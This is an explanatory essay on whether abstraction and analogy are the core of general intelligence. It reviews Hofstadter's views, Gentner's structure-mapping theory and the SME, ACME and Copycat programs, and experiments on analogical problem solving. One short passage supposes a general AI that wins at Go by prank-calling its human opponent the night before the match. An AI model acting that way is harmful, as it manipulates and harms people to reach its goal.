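# Abstraction and analogy as the core of general intelligence, and their part in the pursuit of more complex goals

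## What does it mean to call abstraction and analogy the core of intelligence?

Abstraction and analogy are closely related mental abilities. Abstraction is keeping what several cases share and dropping the rest. Analogy is matching two situations in which the same relations hold among different things, as when a teacher explains electric current by comparing it to water in pipes. Some cognitive scientists and AI researchers hold that general intelligence consists mainly of these abilities. A further claim is that they let a mind pursue goals that are longer-term, more abstract or newly invented.

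LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, has an encyclopedia entry that illustrates abstraction and analogy with one example. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, both by instinct. A person who sees a hive and a dam can imagine an enormous dam reinforced by a honeycomb inside it.

To imagine a honeycombed dam, the person has to abstract a pattern from the hive (a lattice of cells that stiffens whatever it fills) and apply it to a structure with a different size, material and purpose. The *core claim* is that general intelligence consists mainly of feats like this. Whether the person then tries to build the dam is a separate question, though nobody could want a honeycombed dam until someone had imagined one. The *goal claim* is that abstraction and analogy lead an agent to pursue more complex goals.

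The claim that abstraction and analogy are the core of intelligence is easy to confuse with the claim that they lead to more complex goals, but neither implies the other. A mind could be excellent at spotting shared patterns and still only ever want simple things, such as food. Analogy could also be the source of people's new goals even if intelligence depended mostly on memory or language.

The entry neither supports nor disputes the core claim. It uses "general intelligence" for whatever lets people learn a huge variety of subjects that evolution never built into them. It compares humans with chimpanzees, which share about 95 percent of human DNA and have brains a third the size of ours, but do not engineer skyscrapers. IQ is different because it concerns differences among people. There are also other definitions of general intelligence, such as the AI researcher François Chollet's, which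 is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The fuller text on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum, offers only a loose guess about the mechanism: some new mental procedures, some improvements to old ones, and bigger brains and other resources, with nobody knowing how many items belong on the list. The honeycombed dam therefore illustrates the ability that needs explaining, but isn't evidence that analogy explains it.

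### Agents, goals and machines

An *agent* is anything that chooses its actions based on the outcomes it prefers, such as a person, an animal or a program. A *goal* is an outcome the agent works toward, and a *subgoal* is a state it aims for on the way to a goal. One goal is *more complex* than another if it needs a longer chain of steps, if its content is more abstract, or if it combines simpler goals in a new way. A goal can be complex in one of these ways but not in another. For example, digging a tunnel through a hill with a spoon takes a great many steps but hardly any abstraction, whereas being fair to a friend is an abstract goal that may take only one step.

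An example in the GreaterWrong text shows why the goal claim needs its own evidence. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is built on *neural networks*, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs are right. AlphaGo steers toward a won position and plans only among legal Go moves. A more general AI with the same goal might learn that its opponent is human, that humans play worse when they are tired, and that a ringing telephone wakes them, and then place a prank call the night before the match. Greater generality can therefore lead to longer and much stranger chains of subgoals without changing the final goal.

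Much of the recent argument about analogy in machines concerns *language models*, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next.

### One leak, four words

*Categorisation* means treating a new thing as one of a kind already known. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, describes it as treating different things as the same. For example, a householder sees water dripping from under a kitchen sink and thinks "leak", despite never having looked at that pipe before and the drip only roughly resembling earlier leaks. Categorising the drip as a leak lets the householder infer more about it, so they expect a puddle and look for a hole.

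*Abstraction* forms a general kind from particular cases by keeping what they share and dropping the rest. For example, a dripping pipe, a punctured tyre and a torn bag of flour all have something escaping through a gap in whatever should hold it. Someone who has dealt with all three can keep that shared feature and drop the water, the rubber and the flour. The word "abstraction" covers both this act and the resulting representation. Abstraction comes in degrees, and Lupyan holds that all categorisation involves some. Calling an animal a Schnauzer leaves out a few of its details, calling it a dog leaves out more, and calling it an animal leaves out more still.

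A month later, the same householder notices that the savings account keeps shrinking, although nobody has bought anything large. The cause is a few forgotten subscriptions. Money corresponds to water, the account to a tank, and each subscription to a small hole. This correspondence is an *analogy*, which Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike.

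The leaking tank is the *source*, the familiar situation. The bank account is the *target*, the less familiar one, and the set of correspondences between them is the *mapping*. A *relation* links things, as when water escapes through a hole. A *higher-order relation* links relations, as when the escape causes the level to fall. Most of the analogy's value is in that causal link, because it lets the householder apply advice about the tank, to stop the holes before pouring more in, to the account. Acting on that advice is *transfer*, the use in one situation of something learned in another. Transfer is near if the two situations look alike and far if, like a tank and a bank statement, they do not. If the householder later remembers the shared structure without the pipes or subscriptions, that structure is a *schema*, an abstraction drawn from analogous cases.

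*Metaphor* describes the target in the words of the source, as in "our budget is leaking". Some linguists think that people understand whole topics, such as time, through stock metaphors. With enough repetition, a metaphor stops feeling like one. People don't usually think of plumbing when they read "the minister's office leaked the memo". Philip Ball (2013) opens a book review with the same observation. He stored a file in a folder on his desktop, and he points out that a file was once a sheaf of papers, a folder a cardboard sleeve, and a desktop a wooden surface.

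It is hard to say where in this series categorisation turns into analogy. The pipe and the tyre are plainly leaks, and calling the budget a leak seems to be an analogy. But the memo is a leak by any dictionary definition, even though it has less in common with a pipe than the budget does.

### Hofstadter's argument

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter writes in *Presidential Lectures*, an essay that first appeared in 2001, that analogy is "everything, or very nearly so". He dislikes the phrase "analogical reasoning" because it treats analogy as a special kind of reasoning, and he thinks reasoning itself is far from the centre of human thought.

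Hofstadter's argument starts from perception. Millions of dots of light land on the retina, and the mind turns them into a concept such as "duck" or "Victorian house". In his account, perceiving something means that it triggers a category already in memory. Different senses can trigger the same category. Someone reading a newspaper article about one group violently driving another out of a region may think of "ethnic cleansing", even if the article never uses the phrase. The phrase would come just as readily to someone who heard the article read aloud or read it in Braille. He calls this process "high-level perception".

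A new thing never matches a stored category exactly. Every duck differs from every earlier duck, so the match has to be approximate. Few psychologists would dispute this much, and Lupyan makes the same observation.

Hofstadter's argument rests on his next claim, that inexactly matching something old in memory to something new, when the two differ in countless ways, simply *is* analogy-making. "How could anyone deny this?" he asks, though several of his colleagues have. If one grants the point, the rest follows. Each time a mind stretches a concept to cover a new case, it makes another analogy, and these analogies accumulate into the concept, which Hofstadter calls "a package of analogies."

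Hofstadter's best example is the word "shadow". A tree casts a shadow where it blocks the light. The dry country east of Oregon's Cascade mountains lies in a rain shadow, because the mountains stop the rain. After a snowfall there may be a round green patch under a tree, which one could call a snow shadow, though few people do. A girl who joins the school swimming team when her mother swam in the Olympics is in her mother's shadow. Hofstadter himself extends the word to the decades of low births in a population decimated by war, as if the dead were an obstacle in a stream of people flowing through time, with a thinly populated region behind it. In every case except the swimmer's, which fits more loosely, something flows, something blocks it, and less arrives on the far side. No clear boundary separates the standard uses from the invented ones, and Hofstadter thinks analogy blurs every concept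 in this way.

The example is strong evidence that *some* concepts spread by analogy, but he needs to show more than that. The dispute is about whether "duck" works like "shadow".

The second ingredient is *chunking*, the lifelong process of combining small concepts into larger ones that the mind handles as single units. Experienced chess players see a board as a few strategically meaningful groups, which is why they can choose good moves almost at once and remember positions for years, while a beginner sees scattered pieces. Hofstadter guesses that babies are to life as beginners are to chess. A baby sees the world as though through a randomly drifting keyhole and remembers no events because it has no concept large enough to frame a whole one. As the chunks grow, the mind can perceive and store whole events that last hours, days or weeks.

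He uses the same idea to explain why the years seem to speed up. An older person divides each year into fewer, larger pieces, so that, very roughly, the *n*th year of life feels 1/*n* as long as the first, and year 70 goes by twice as fast as year 35. He includes the formula for entertainment and presents the whole explanation as a hunch. The extension from chess skill, which is real, to infant memory is also speculation.

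Chunking also doesn't quite fit the slogan, because it combines small concepts into a big one, and combining isn't obviously a kind of matching. Hofstadter links the two by saying that the finished chunks, however large, come to mind through inexact matching, just as "duck" does. His evidence is a story about himself. He was trying to rearrange the letters of the surname Kolodner into an English word. The ordinary arrangements failed, and he grew excited about beginning with a silent "k", as in "kn". As that hope faded too, he remembered a day about fifteen years earlier when he had waited for a friend at the far end of a long pier in a Danish fishing village, hoping for a romantic sort of reunion, instead of strolling around the streets, where they would probably have met anyway. The streets map onto the ordinary letter orders, the end of the pier onto the clever "kn", and his disappointment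 on the pier onto his disappointment with "kn".

Hofstadter describes thought as a loop of such episodes. Something comes up from long-term memory, the mind unpacks part of it and perceives what is inside, and that perception calls up something else. The *FARG Research Overview*, from his research group at the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, describes a continuum from recognising the colour red, through recognising a mess in the back seat of a car and a mess in a friend's love life, to recognising the irony of a surgeon dying of the disease she used to cure. It attributes all of these to one mechanism that operates many times per second. Hofstadter still held this view in his book with the psychologist Emmanuel Sander. The Brooklyn Rail's review of the book, *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), quotes its thesis that spotting analogies "pervades every moment of our thought".

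Hofstadter discusses goals in two paragraphs. He suggests that each person builds up a set of favourite high-level concepts and keeps trying to see the world in terms of them. When a perception causes mental discomfort, the person looks for another way to see the situation. He says this bias makes the loop strongly goal-driven. He may be right, but the bias only explains why someone's thoughts keep returning to favourite themes, not how anyone comes to adopt a longer or newly invented goal. Even the most ambitious version of the core claim therefore barely addresses how abstraction and analogy contribute to the pursuit of more complex goals.

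### One process among several

Other leading researchers on analogy consider it very important, but not the whole of cognition. Gentner and Smith (2013) call it "a core mechanism of human cognition" and arguably *the* major contributor to human mental powers. Gentner, Holyoak and Kokinov (2001), in *The analogical mind*, the volume in which Hofstadter's essay first appeared, say a case can be made that analogy is the very core of cognition.

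In *Why We're So Smart* (2003), the psychologist Dedre Gentner lists skills that set people apart, among them drawing abstractions from particulars, chaining statements to reach a new conclusion, thinking about other times and possible worlds, and using symbols. She attributes these skills to an exceptional ability to learn by analogy, to symbol systems such as language and mathematics, and to the way each strengthens the other. In her account, analogy would achieve much less without words for relations, such as "cause", "barrier" and "carnivore". Keith Holyoak, another of the field's founders, also places analogy alongside language. The publisher's description of his book *The Human Edge* includes both in a "trinity" of special human capacities.

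Gentner also gives analogy rules of its own. Consider some of her example sentences:

- The dog chased the cat.
- The coyote chased the lynx.
- The shark chased the mackerel.
- Amalgamated Tire Co. made a takeover bid for Racine Ironworks.

The dog and the coyote are similar animals doing the same thing, so anyone can match those sentences at once. The sentence about the shark takes slightly more effort, and the one about the tyre company shares only the relation between pursuer and pursued. Gentner holds that a single process of comparison handles the whole series, and that comparison gets harder as the objects become less alike. Gentner and Markman (1997) summarise this as "similarity is like analogy". Gentner is therefore closer to Hofstadter than the tone of their dispute suggests, since both think the same mechanism produces everyday likeness and far-fetched analogy.

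Gentner makes specific claims about how analogy works. Under her theory, structure-mapping, each element of the source pairs with at most one element of the target, and people prefer matches in which the relations are connected to one another, for instance by cause and effect. She also divides the use of an analogy into stages, in which a person retrieves a source from memory, maps it onto the target, and evaluates what the mapping suggests. Any of these stages can fail while the others work, and experimenters can test for this.

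Hofstadter's camp rejects the division into stages because it sees building a picture of a situation and matching it to another as too entangled to study separately. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, reply that entangled processes can still be studied separately. The heart and lungs depend on each other completely, yet physiologists have learned a great deal by studying each as its own system.

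Even so, there is evidence that perception and comparison are entangled. Forbus and colleagues describe an experiment by Douglas Medin and others with a drawing of a creature whose hand has an ambiguous number of prongs. People who compared it with a three-pronged creature said that both had three prongs, while people who compared the same drawing with a four-pronged creature said that both had four. So a comparison can change what a person sees, but only within limits, since the drawing does not support a reading with six prongs. These results fit two processes that take turns and correct each other at least as well as they fit one indivisible process.

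Gentner reports that Holyoak's early work defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal" and proposed that what a person is trying to achieve guides the mapping. A householder who wants to save money will notice different parallels from one who wants to write a poem about money. In this account, the goal comes first and selects the analogy. Analogies could also produce goals, as the goal claim requires, but Holyoak's account is not evidence that they do.

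### What could show the claim false?

If recognising a duck counts as an analogy, then every waking moment confirms that analogy is the core of thought, but only because no observation could count against it. A reviewer of Hofstadter and Sander's *Surfaces and Essences* in the New York Journal of Books found the claim shallow, "perhaps even a tautology".

Lupyan mentions a rival slogan from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, that cognition is categorisation. Harnad and Hofstadter appear to disagree about the core of the mind, but if every act of categorising is an analogy by definition, both can cite the same facts and no experiment can favour one over the other. The distinction between categorisation and analogy may never have been clear. Ramscar and Pain raised this question in 1996 in *Can a real distinction be made between cognitive theories of analogy*, where they noted that research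 on analogy had detailed models of the process and research on categorisation had nothing comparable. If there is no real distinction, calling analogy the core of the mind adds nothing to calling categorisation the core.

Animals make the problem worse. In a 1956 experiment that Lupyan describes, Guttman and Kalish trained pigeons to associate a green light with food. The birds pecked most at the trained colour, and less the further the light's colour was from it. A pigeon that pecks at a slightly bluer green is inexactly matching something new to something old, which is an analogy by Hofstadter's definition. Bees and beavers must then make analogies too, so analogy by itself cannot explain why only the person came up with a dam full of honeycomb.

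Hofstadter could answer that people have vastly more concepts than pigeons do, and vastly bigger ones. That may well be right, but then the number of concepts and the chunking that built them explain the difference between a person and a pigeon, while analogy is common to both.

He admits that his view "may be overly ambitious" and might even be "somewhat wrong". Many good ideas turn out to explain a great deal, but less than their proponents first claimed. He compares his essay to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, which mostly presented familiar facts from a new angle, such as seeing a chicken as an egg's way of making another egg. The broad version of his view seems best read the same way, as a new angle that can be fruitful even if it isn't the sort of thing that is true or false.

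Forbus and colleagues are less patient. They find the idea of analogy as high-level perception "too vague to be useful as a technical proposal". They also object to his proposal to test a computer model of analogy by comparing its answers with the judgments of a handful of friends in casual conversation. With that method, they write, "it is hard to find out when one is wrong". They were defending their own models against his criticism, but they are right about the test.

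The core claim can be tested if "analogy" means only finding the same relations among different things, and plain recognition is classed as categorisation. The claim is then that this ability, together with the abstractions it produces, does more than any other to help a mind learn unfamiliar subjects. It would count against the claim if people who are good at finding such matches were no better at learning anything else, if some other ability explained their advantage, or if a machine learned widely without this ability.

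The idea that remindings like the one on the pier in Denmark drive thought can be tested. If it is right, people should readily recall past situations that share only relations with the present one. In early memory experiments they mostly did not, and instead recalled cases that looked like the new one on the surface. Hofstadter and Sander, among others, objected that memorising an experimenter's materials is nothing like real life. So Trench and Minervino (whose 2015 study Gentner describes) used popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They asked participants to use an analogy to argue for a course of action in a new situation, which was always analogous to a scene in one of the films. When the situation also resembled the scene on the surface, 70 percent of participants retrieved the film and used it, compared with 30 percent when it did not.

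Thirty percent is still a substantial share, and Hofstadter's pier presumably belongs with those cases. But more than twice as many people found the source when it looked like the problem. On the broad definition, both groups were making analogies, so the result has no bearing on whether analogy is central to intelligence. On the narrow one, it counts against the picture of a mind that constantly leaps between distant likenesses, since most of the people who needed a distant analogy had a useful one in memory and did not retrieve it.

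## How does a mind match one situation to another?

A person who has both a source and a target in mind still has to work out what corresponds to what. Any two situations share countless features, and most of them don't matter. For example, batteries and reservoirs may both tend to be cylindrical, but that isn't a good reason to compare them.

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) argues that sharing more features does not necessarily make an analogy better. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something, even though they differ in size, shape, colour and substance. Likewise, 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4, and just as truly as 200 is to 400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

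### Gentner's rules

Structure-mapping theory assumes that a mind describes a situation in terms of objects, attributes of single objects (the sun is yellow), and relations between objects.

The theory then constrains the mapping. Correspondence is one-to-one, so the sun can't correspond to both the nucleus and the electron. If two relations correspond, the things they link must also correspond, in the same roles. So if "the sun attracts the planet" matches "the nucleus attracts the electron", the sun matches the nucleus and the planet matches the electron. Relations take priority over attributes, so the mapping leaves out the sun's yellowness.

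That still leaves too many relations. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, and the two relations have the same form. But people who hear that an atom is like the solar system carry over the difference in mass and ignore the difference in temperature. Gentner explains this with a *systematicity principle*, under which people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a system connected by higher-order relations such as "causes".

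In the solar system, mass, distance, attraction and orbit form such a system. If the attraction weakened, the distance would grow. If the planet were the more massive body, the sun would revolve around it. Newton's law expresses these dependencies:

*F* = *G* × *m*(sun) × *m*(planet) / *R*²

Here *F* is the attraction, *G* is a constant and *R* is the distance. The same force equals each body's mass times its acceleration, so the lighter body moves more. An equation of the same form holds for the atom, with electric charges replacing the masses in the force term. Temperature appears in neither equation, so "hotter than" is not linked to the relations they describe.

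These rules depend only on the form of the descriptions, not their content. Gentner thinks a rule that favoured sensible or relevant content would prevent analogies from conveying anything new. People can parse "man bites dog" before deciding whether to believe it, and she wants a theory in which they can likewise work out what an analogy implies before deciding whether it is true.

Gentner also treats analogy and abstraction as two points on a continuum. As the source loses its particulars, drawing an analogy turns into applying a general law. In "The hydrogen atom is like our solar system," many facts about the sun don't carry over to the atom. Everything carries over in "The hydrogen atom is a central force system," because the source is already a bare structure with a central object and a peripheral one.

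### Water and heat, step by step

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program, usually called SME. One of their examples compares water running through a pipe from a beaker to a vial with heat running along a bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. The program's description of the water contains these statements:

- The pressure in the beaker is greater than the pressure in the vial.
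- The diameter of the beaker is greater than the diameter of the vial.
- Water flows from the beaker to the vial through the pipe.
- The pressure difference causes the flow.
- The water is a liquid and has a flat top.

The description of the heat is shorter:

- The temperature of the coffee is greater than the temperature of the ice cube.
- Heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube through the bar.
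- The coffee is a liquid and has a flat top.

Nothing in the second list gives a cause for the flow of heat.

SME begins with *local matches*. It pairs any two statements that use the same relation, so each "greater than" in the water description pairs with the only one in the heat description. The rule is looser for quantities, so pressure may pair with temperature if both fill the same slot in matching relations. Objects pair purely by role. The beaker pairs with the coffee because each is on the greater side of its comparison. This produces 14 local matches, many of which contradict one another. Pressure and diameter both pair with temperature. Water pairs with heat, because both flow, and also with coffee, because both are flat-topped liquids.

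Next the program finds *consistent clusters*. For each match, it works out which pairs of objects the match requires and which other matches those pairs rule out. It discards any match whose parts don't match. This leaves a few small, internally consistent clusters: one about pressure, one about diameter, one about flow, and the two surface matches between water and coffee.

SME then *merges* clusters, starting with those that belong to the same statement in the source. The pressure difference and the flow both belong to the "causes" statement, so they join. SME then joins any other compatible clusters until none can grow further. The diameter cluster would have been compatible with the flow cluster, but flow has already joined pressure, and pressure and diameter cannot both correspond to temperature. The surface cluster also stays separate, because water cannot correspond to both heat and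 coffee. This leaves three rival mappings.

*Scoring* decides between the mappings. Each match gets some points of its own and passes 80 percent of its score down to the matches beneath it, so a pair of objects scores well if it has a lot of matched structure above it. The pair beaker and coffee scores 0.93, while pipe and bar scores 0.63. A mapping's score is the sum of the scores of its matches. The diameter mapping gets 0.65 for the two "greater than" statements, 0.71 for each of the two pairs of quantities and 0.93 for each of the two pairs of objects, for a total of 3.94. The surface mapping scores 2.44. The pressure mapping wins by a wide margin because it contains five matches worth the same as those in the diameter mapping and also matches flow with flow, water with heat, and pipe with bar.

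Finally, SME draws *candidate inferences*. It looks for statements in the source that connect to the winning mapping but have no counterpart in the target, such as "the pressure difference causes the flow". It then replaces each part with its partner to produce a new statement about the target, "the temperature difference causes the flow of heat". The statement about diameters doesn't connect to the mapping, so SME doesn't carry it over.

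If the heat description had not mentioned flow, the program would have inferred a flow as well, with placeholders meaning roughly "something like water" and "something like a pipe". Scientists did much the same when they compared heat to water and concluded that heat was a fluid, caloric, which turned out not to exist. Falkenhainer and colleagues therefore call every candidate inference a surmise, which some other process has to check.

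The higher-order relation "causes" determines the outcome early, by putting pressure and flow into one cluster before diameter can join it. It adds nothing to the score, since the target has no "causes" statement to match it with.

Falkenhainer and colleagues also tested matching without the rule that relations must be identical. They let any statement match any other and kept only the preference for connected structure. The water and heat example then produced 74 local matches and 26 mappings. Four mappings tied for first, and two of those used diameter instead of pressure. So systematicity cannot pick out the right analogy alone, and also needs descriptions in which the important relations already have the same names.

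To test whether people work this way, the same researchers ran SME on short stories that volunteers had also judged. In one, a hawk called Karla gives some of her feathers to a hunter, who promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In another, a small country sells its computers to a warlike neighbour and receives a similar promise. In a third, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who later shoots her anyway. SME scored the country story as a better analogy for Karla's than the eagle story, by 22.4 to 16.8. The volunteers also judged the analogous stories sounder than the ones that merely looked alike, and their rankings agreed with SME's for every set of stories in the simulation. But there were only five sets, and the researchers, rather than the volunteers, wrote the descriptions SME used.

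The original program also built every possible mapping, and in the worst case the number of steps this takes grows factorially. *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) describes the later version, which starts from the best-scoring cluster, adds whatever is compatible and keeps at most three mappings. This is a more believable model of something a person does in a second or two.

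### What the reasoner wants

Suppose Ann is Bob's boss, and Bob is in love with Ann. In another office, Dave is Eve's boss, and Dave is in love with Eve. Ann corresponds to Dave if we match the bosses, and to Eve if we match the people who are loved. A one-to-one mapping can't include both matches. The two mappings have equally good structure, so the choice depends on which relation matters to the person comparing the offices, and an employment lawyer would choose Dave where a romantic novelist would choose Eve.

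Holyoak defines analogy as similarity with respect to a goal because of cases like this. In structure-mapping theory, the reasoner considers the goal after the matching, when judging whether a mapping is useful. Holyoak thinks the goal influences the matching itself. In the theory he developed with the philosopher Paul Thagard, which he sets out in a 2005 handbook chapter, people look for a mapping that pairs similar things, keeps the structures parallel and gives weight to whatever matters for the goal. These are three pressures on the mapping, and a strong one can make up for a weak one.

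Holyoak and Thagard built this into a program called ACME, the Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine. ACME is a network in which each unit stands for one possible correspondence, such as "Ann goes with Dave". Units that support each other raise each other's activation, while competing units, such as "Ann goes with Dave" and "Ann goes with Eve", lower each other's. Units also gain activation if the things they match are similar in meaning or if the match is relevant to the goal. The program updates all the activation levels repeatedly until they stop changing, and the most active units make up the mapping.

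One of its examples compares the run-up to the 1991 Gulf War with the run-up to the Second World War. Saddam is president of Iraq, and Iraq invades Kuwait. Hitler is Führer of Germany, and Germany occupies Austria. Iraq and Germany each appear second in the first statement about them and first in the next. The unit pairing Iraq with Germany therefore gets support from both pairs of statements, and its rivals get less. As its activation rises, it suppresses those rivals and helps activate the units pairing Saddam with Hitler and Kuwait with Austria.

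In the two offices, this kind of support is evenly balanced, so the goal determines the match. The network settles on matching Ann with Dave if it feeds activation to the correspondence between the two boss relations, and Ann with Eve if it feeds activation to the one between the love relations instead.

Treating every constraint as a pressure can lead a program to blend mappings that people keep separate. In their 1998 reply to Hofstadter's group, Forbus and colleagues describe two pictures, one of a robot repairing something and the other of a man repairing a robot. People can match robot with robot, or repairer with repairer, but they don't mix the two schemes. SME also produces the two mappings separately, whereas ACME tends to blend them into one.

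The disagreement over goals has narrowed since then. SME now accepts "match filters", which let a larger task impose requirements on the mapping. Gentner also includes relevance to the goal among the tests an analogy must pass, at least when the reasoner has a goal. The remaining dispute is about how early in the process the goal has an effect.

### Copycat

SME and ACME both start from finished descriptions. Hofstadter and his student Melanie Mitchell designed Copycat, which works only with letters of the alphabet, to build its descriptions as it goes. In one of its puzzles, abc becomes abd, and Copycat must work out what xyz becomes.

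The obvious rule, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, fails here because z has no next letter and Copycat's alphabet doesn't wrap around to a.

Copycat's permanent knowledge is a network called the Slipnet, which contains concepts such as "successor", "predecessor", "first" and "last". Forbus and colleagues explain that the links in this network are weighted by how easily one concept can "slip" into another, or stand in for it in a match. Each concept also has a depth, and deep concepts slip less readily than shallow ones.

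A separate workspace holds the three strings and any structure the program has built on them so far. Many small processes, called codelets, build this structure. One might register that b follows a, another might group three letters into a run, and a third might tentatively link c to z. The codelets compete, and the program chooses which one acts next largely at random. A number called the *temperature* controls how random the program's choices are. It is high while the structures in the workspace fit together badly, which makes the choices more random, and it falls as they start to fit.

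A run that ends in the answer wyz goes roughly as follows:

1. Codelets describe abc as a run of successors and the change to abd as "replace the rightmost letter with its successor".
2. Other codelets match abc to xyz from left to right, so a goes with x and c goes with z.
3. The program tries to replace z with its successor and fails. The temperature jumps, and codelets start to break up what they had built.
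4. The trouble with z activates the concept "last", because z is the last letter of the alphabet. "Last" has a link to its opposite, "first", and a is the first letter. A codelet proposes that a corresponds to z.
5. Since a is at the left end of its string and z is at the right end, "left" slips into "right". Reading xyz from the right gives z, y, x, so "successor" slips into "predecessor" as well.
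6. The same slips turn the rule into "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor". The x becomes w, and the answer is wyz.

Because so much depends on chance, other runs end differently, often with xyd, from the literal-minded rule of changing the last letter to d. But wyz is the answer that tends to please people once they see it. It treats the two ends of the alphabet as mirror images, and nothing in the puzzle mentions mirrors. SME's rule about identical relations would block this answer, because "successor" and "predecessor" are different relations, unless some other process first redescribed the strings. (Researchers have since given puzzles of this kind to language models.)

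### Who writes the descriptions?

Hofstadter's group holds that structure-mapping programs do the easy part of analogy after a person has done the hard part, which is deciding how to describe each situation. David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter see describing and comparing situations as inseparable. They predicted in a 1992 paper, which Forbus and colleagues quote at length, that relying on rigid, hand-coded descriptions "will in the long run prove to be a dead end". Hofstadter accuses ACME's designers of shrinking each real situation by hand into a "tiny, frozen caricature of itself" that contains little beyond its core.

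He makes the point with a parody that replaces the Second World War with two facts of arithmetic: 5 is greater than 2, and 2 is twice 1. The number 2 appears in both statements, just as Iraq does, and the program treats "Iraq" only as a token that occurs twice. On structure alone, then, Saddam corresponds to 5, Iraq to 2 and Kuwait to 1.

ACME also takes account of similarity of meaning, and SME would reject the parody because "invades" and "is twice" are different relations. But this defence depends on the labels, which a person chose. The water and heat example raises the same doubt. Somebody had already made what was arguably most of the discovery by deciding that heat *flows* from one thing to another through a third, and that this is the same relation as the flowing of water.

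Forbus and colleagues reply that SME's descriptions usually contain misleading material too, as the diameters show, and that people often don't write the descriptions at all. Their main example is Phineas, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that uses SME to learn physics. In one test, Phineas was given the temperature changes of a hot brick in cold water. It had no theory of heat, so it searched its past cases for similar behaviour and found a liquid flowing until two pressures were equal. SME matched the two patterns, pairing pressure with temperature, and applied the explanation of the liquid's flow to the brick. The new theory needed a path for the heat, and Phineas used the brick's immersion in the water, which its general knowledge classed as a form of contact. It then ran a simulation to check whether the theory reproduced the temperatures.

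Phineas is a good answer to the charge that a mapping program can only find what someone has put there for it, because no one had written a theory of heat flow for it to find. It is a weaker answer to the broader charge that such programs rely on material people have prepared for them. Its observations were already described in terms of quantities that rise, fall and become equal. Its designers also wrote the index it used to search its memory, which Forbus and colleagues concede is the program's least psychologically plausible part. Falkenhainer and colleagues add that Phineas normally relaxes the rule requiring identical relations and takes goals into account, so its success isn't clean evidence for the pure theory.

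The criticisms of Copycat made in reply are more damaging. Its designers set the Slipnet's weights and depths by hand and listed all 41 permitted slips. The link from "first" to "last" that makes wyz so pleasing was therefore there from the start. Burns (1995), reviewing Hofstadter's *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, raises a similar worry about the codelets, which the designer also writes in advance. Copycat's problems are also small. Forbus and colleagues count 15 relations in a sample Copycat problem and 88 in a sample Phineas problem.

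They also propose a puzzle that Copycat could not attempt. If abc becomes abd, what does "Mercury, Venus, Earth" become? The answer is "Mercury, Venus, Mars". SME could find it from separate descriptions of the alphabet and the solar system, while Copycat would first have to be given the rule that "closer to the sun" may slip into "earlier in the alphabet".

But SME would also need help, because whether it finds an analogy depends on how the facts are described. Forbus and colleagues explain that it cannot match "Fred is louder than Gina" with "Bruno is bigger than Peewee". It can match them if the same facts are restated to say that Fred's loudness is *greater than* Gina's and Bruno's size is *greater than* Peewee's.

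Forbus and colleagues have the better case on whether describing can be separated from comparing. They note that Mitchell's own account of Copycat cleanly separates the parts that build descriptions from the parts that compare them. Hofstadter's group was right that choosing the description is a large part of the achievement, although their criticism applies to Copycat as well. Forbus and colleagues have since moved some way towards that criticism, writing in 2017 that most models of analogy, including some of their own, had been limited to small examples, hand-coded descriptions and analogy in isolation from the rest of thought.

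If the hard part is coming to describe heat as something that flows, then matching explains less of human intelligence than a program like SME makes it appear. Abstraction, the choice of what to keep and what to drop before any matching begins, explains more.

Comparison may help with that task too. Forbus and colleagues report a study by Laura Kotovsky and Gentner in which four-year-olds had to say which pattern of sizes matched the colour pattern black, grey, black. The right choice was big, little, big, and a typical wrong one was big, big, little. At first the children did no better than chance. They came to see the match after intensive practice with patterns of a single kind, or after learning a word for what the patterns had in common, such as "symmetry". The researchers suspect that young children begin with idiosyncratic descriptions of each kind of thing, and that practice and language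 gradually bring these into a common form, so that each successful comparison makes the next one easier.

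## Do people carry solutions from one problem to another?

SME and ACME receive descriptions of both the source and the target. A person with a new problem usually has only the target and must find a useful source among everything they remember. In the late 1970s, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak began testing how often people manage this.

### The tumour and the fortress

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient will die unless a doctor destroys their stomach tumour, but the doctor cannot operate. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue they pass through. Weak rays would harm neither. How can the doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour and spare the healthy tissue?

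One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour, where their effects add up. Radiotherapy works on nearly the same principle, by rotating the source of the rays around the patient. But people rarely think of this solution. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants did, and the experimenter had prompted both.

Before giving people the puzzle, Gick and Holyoak had them read a story. A dictator rules a country from a central fortress, with roads leading out in all directions. A general needs his whole army to capture the fortress, but the roads are mined so that small groups can pass and a large force would set off the mines. He divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all reach the fortress together. The army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumour, so the general's plan corresponds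 to the converging-rays solution.

In one experiment, some students received the story and the puzzle in a booklet, with a note that the story might give hints. Of the 47 who read about the general's attack, 76 percent proposed converging rays, although some answers were incomplete. Only 8 percent of the 50 students who received no story proposed this.

The story might just have put people in an inventive mood, but changing its ending changed their answers. In a smaller experiment, with ten students in each group, one version had the general find a road without mines. Seven of its ten readers suggested sending the rays through an open passage in the body, such as the oesophagus, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. In another version he tunnelled under the mines, and eight of ten readers suggested cutting the patient open or inserting a tube, even though the puzzle rules out an operation.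 (So did 43 percent of the others, so the tunnel is weaker evidence than the open road.)

The problems had to correspond as well as the solutions. In another version of the story, the general divides his army in exactly the same way, but to stage a parade that the whole country can see at once. Of the people who read that version, 49 percent found the converging-rays solution. Reading the attack story also reduced the number of other ideas people proposed to about half that of people who had read nothing.

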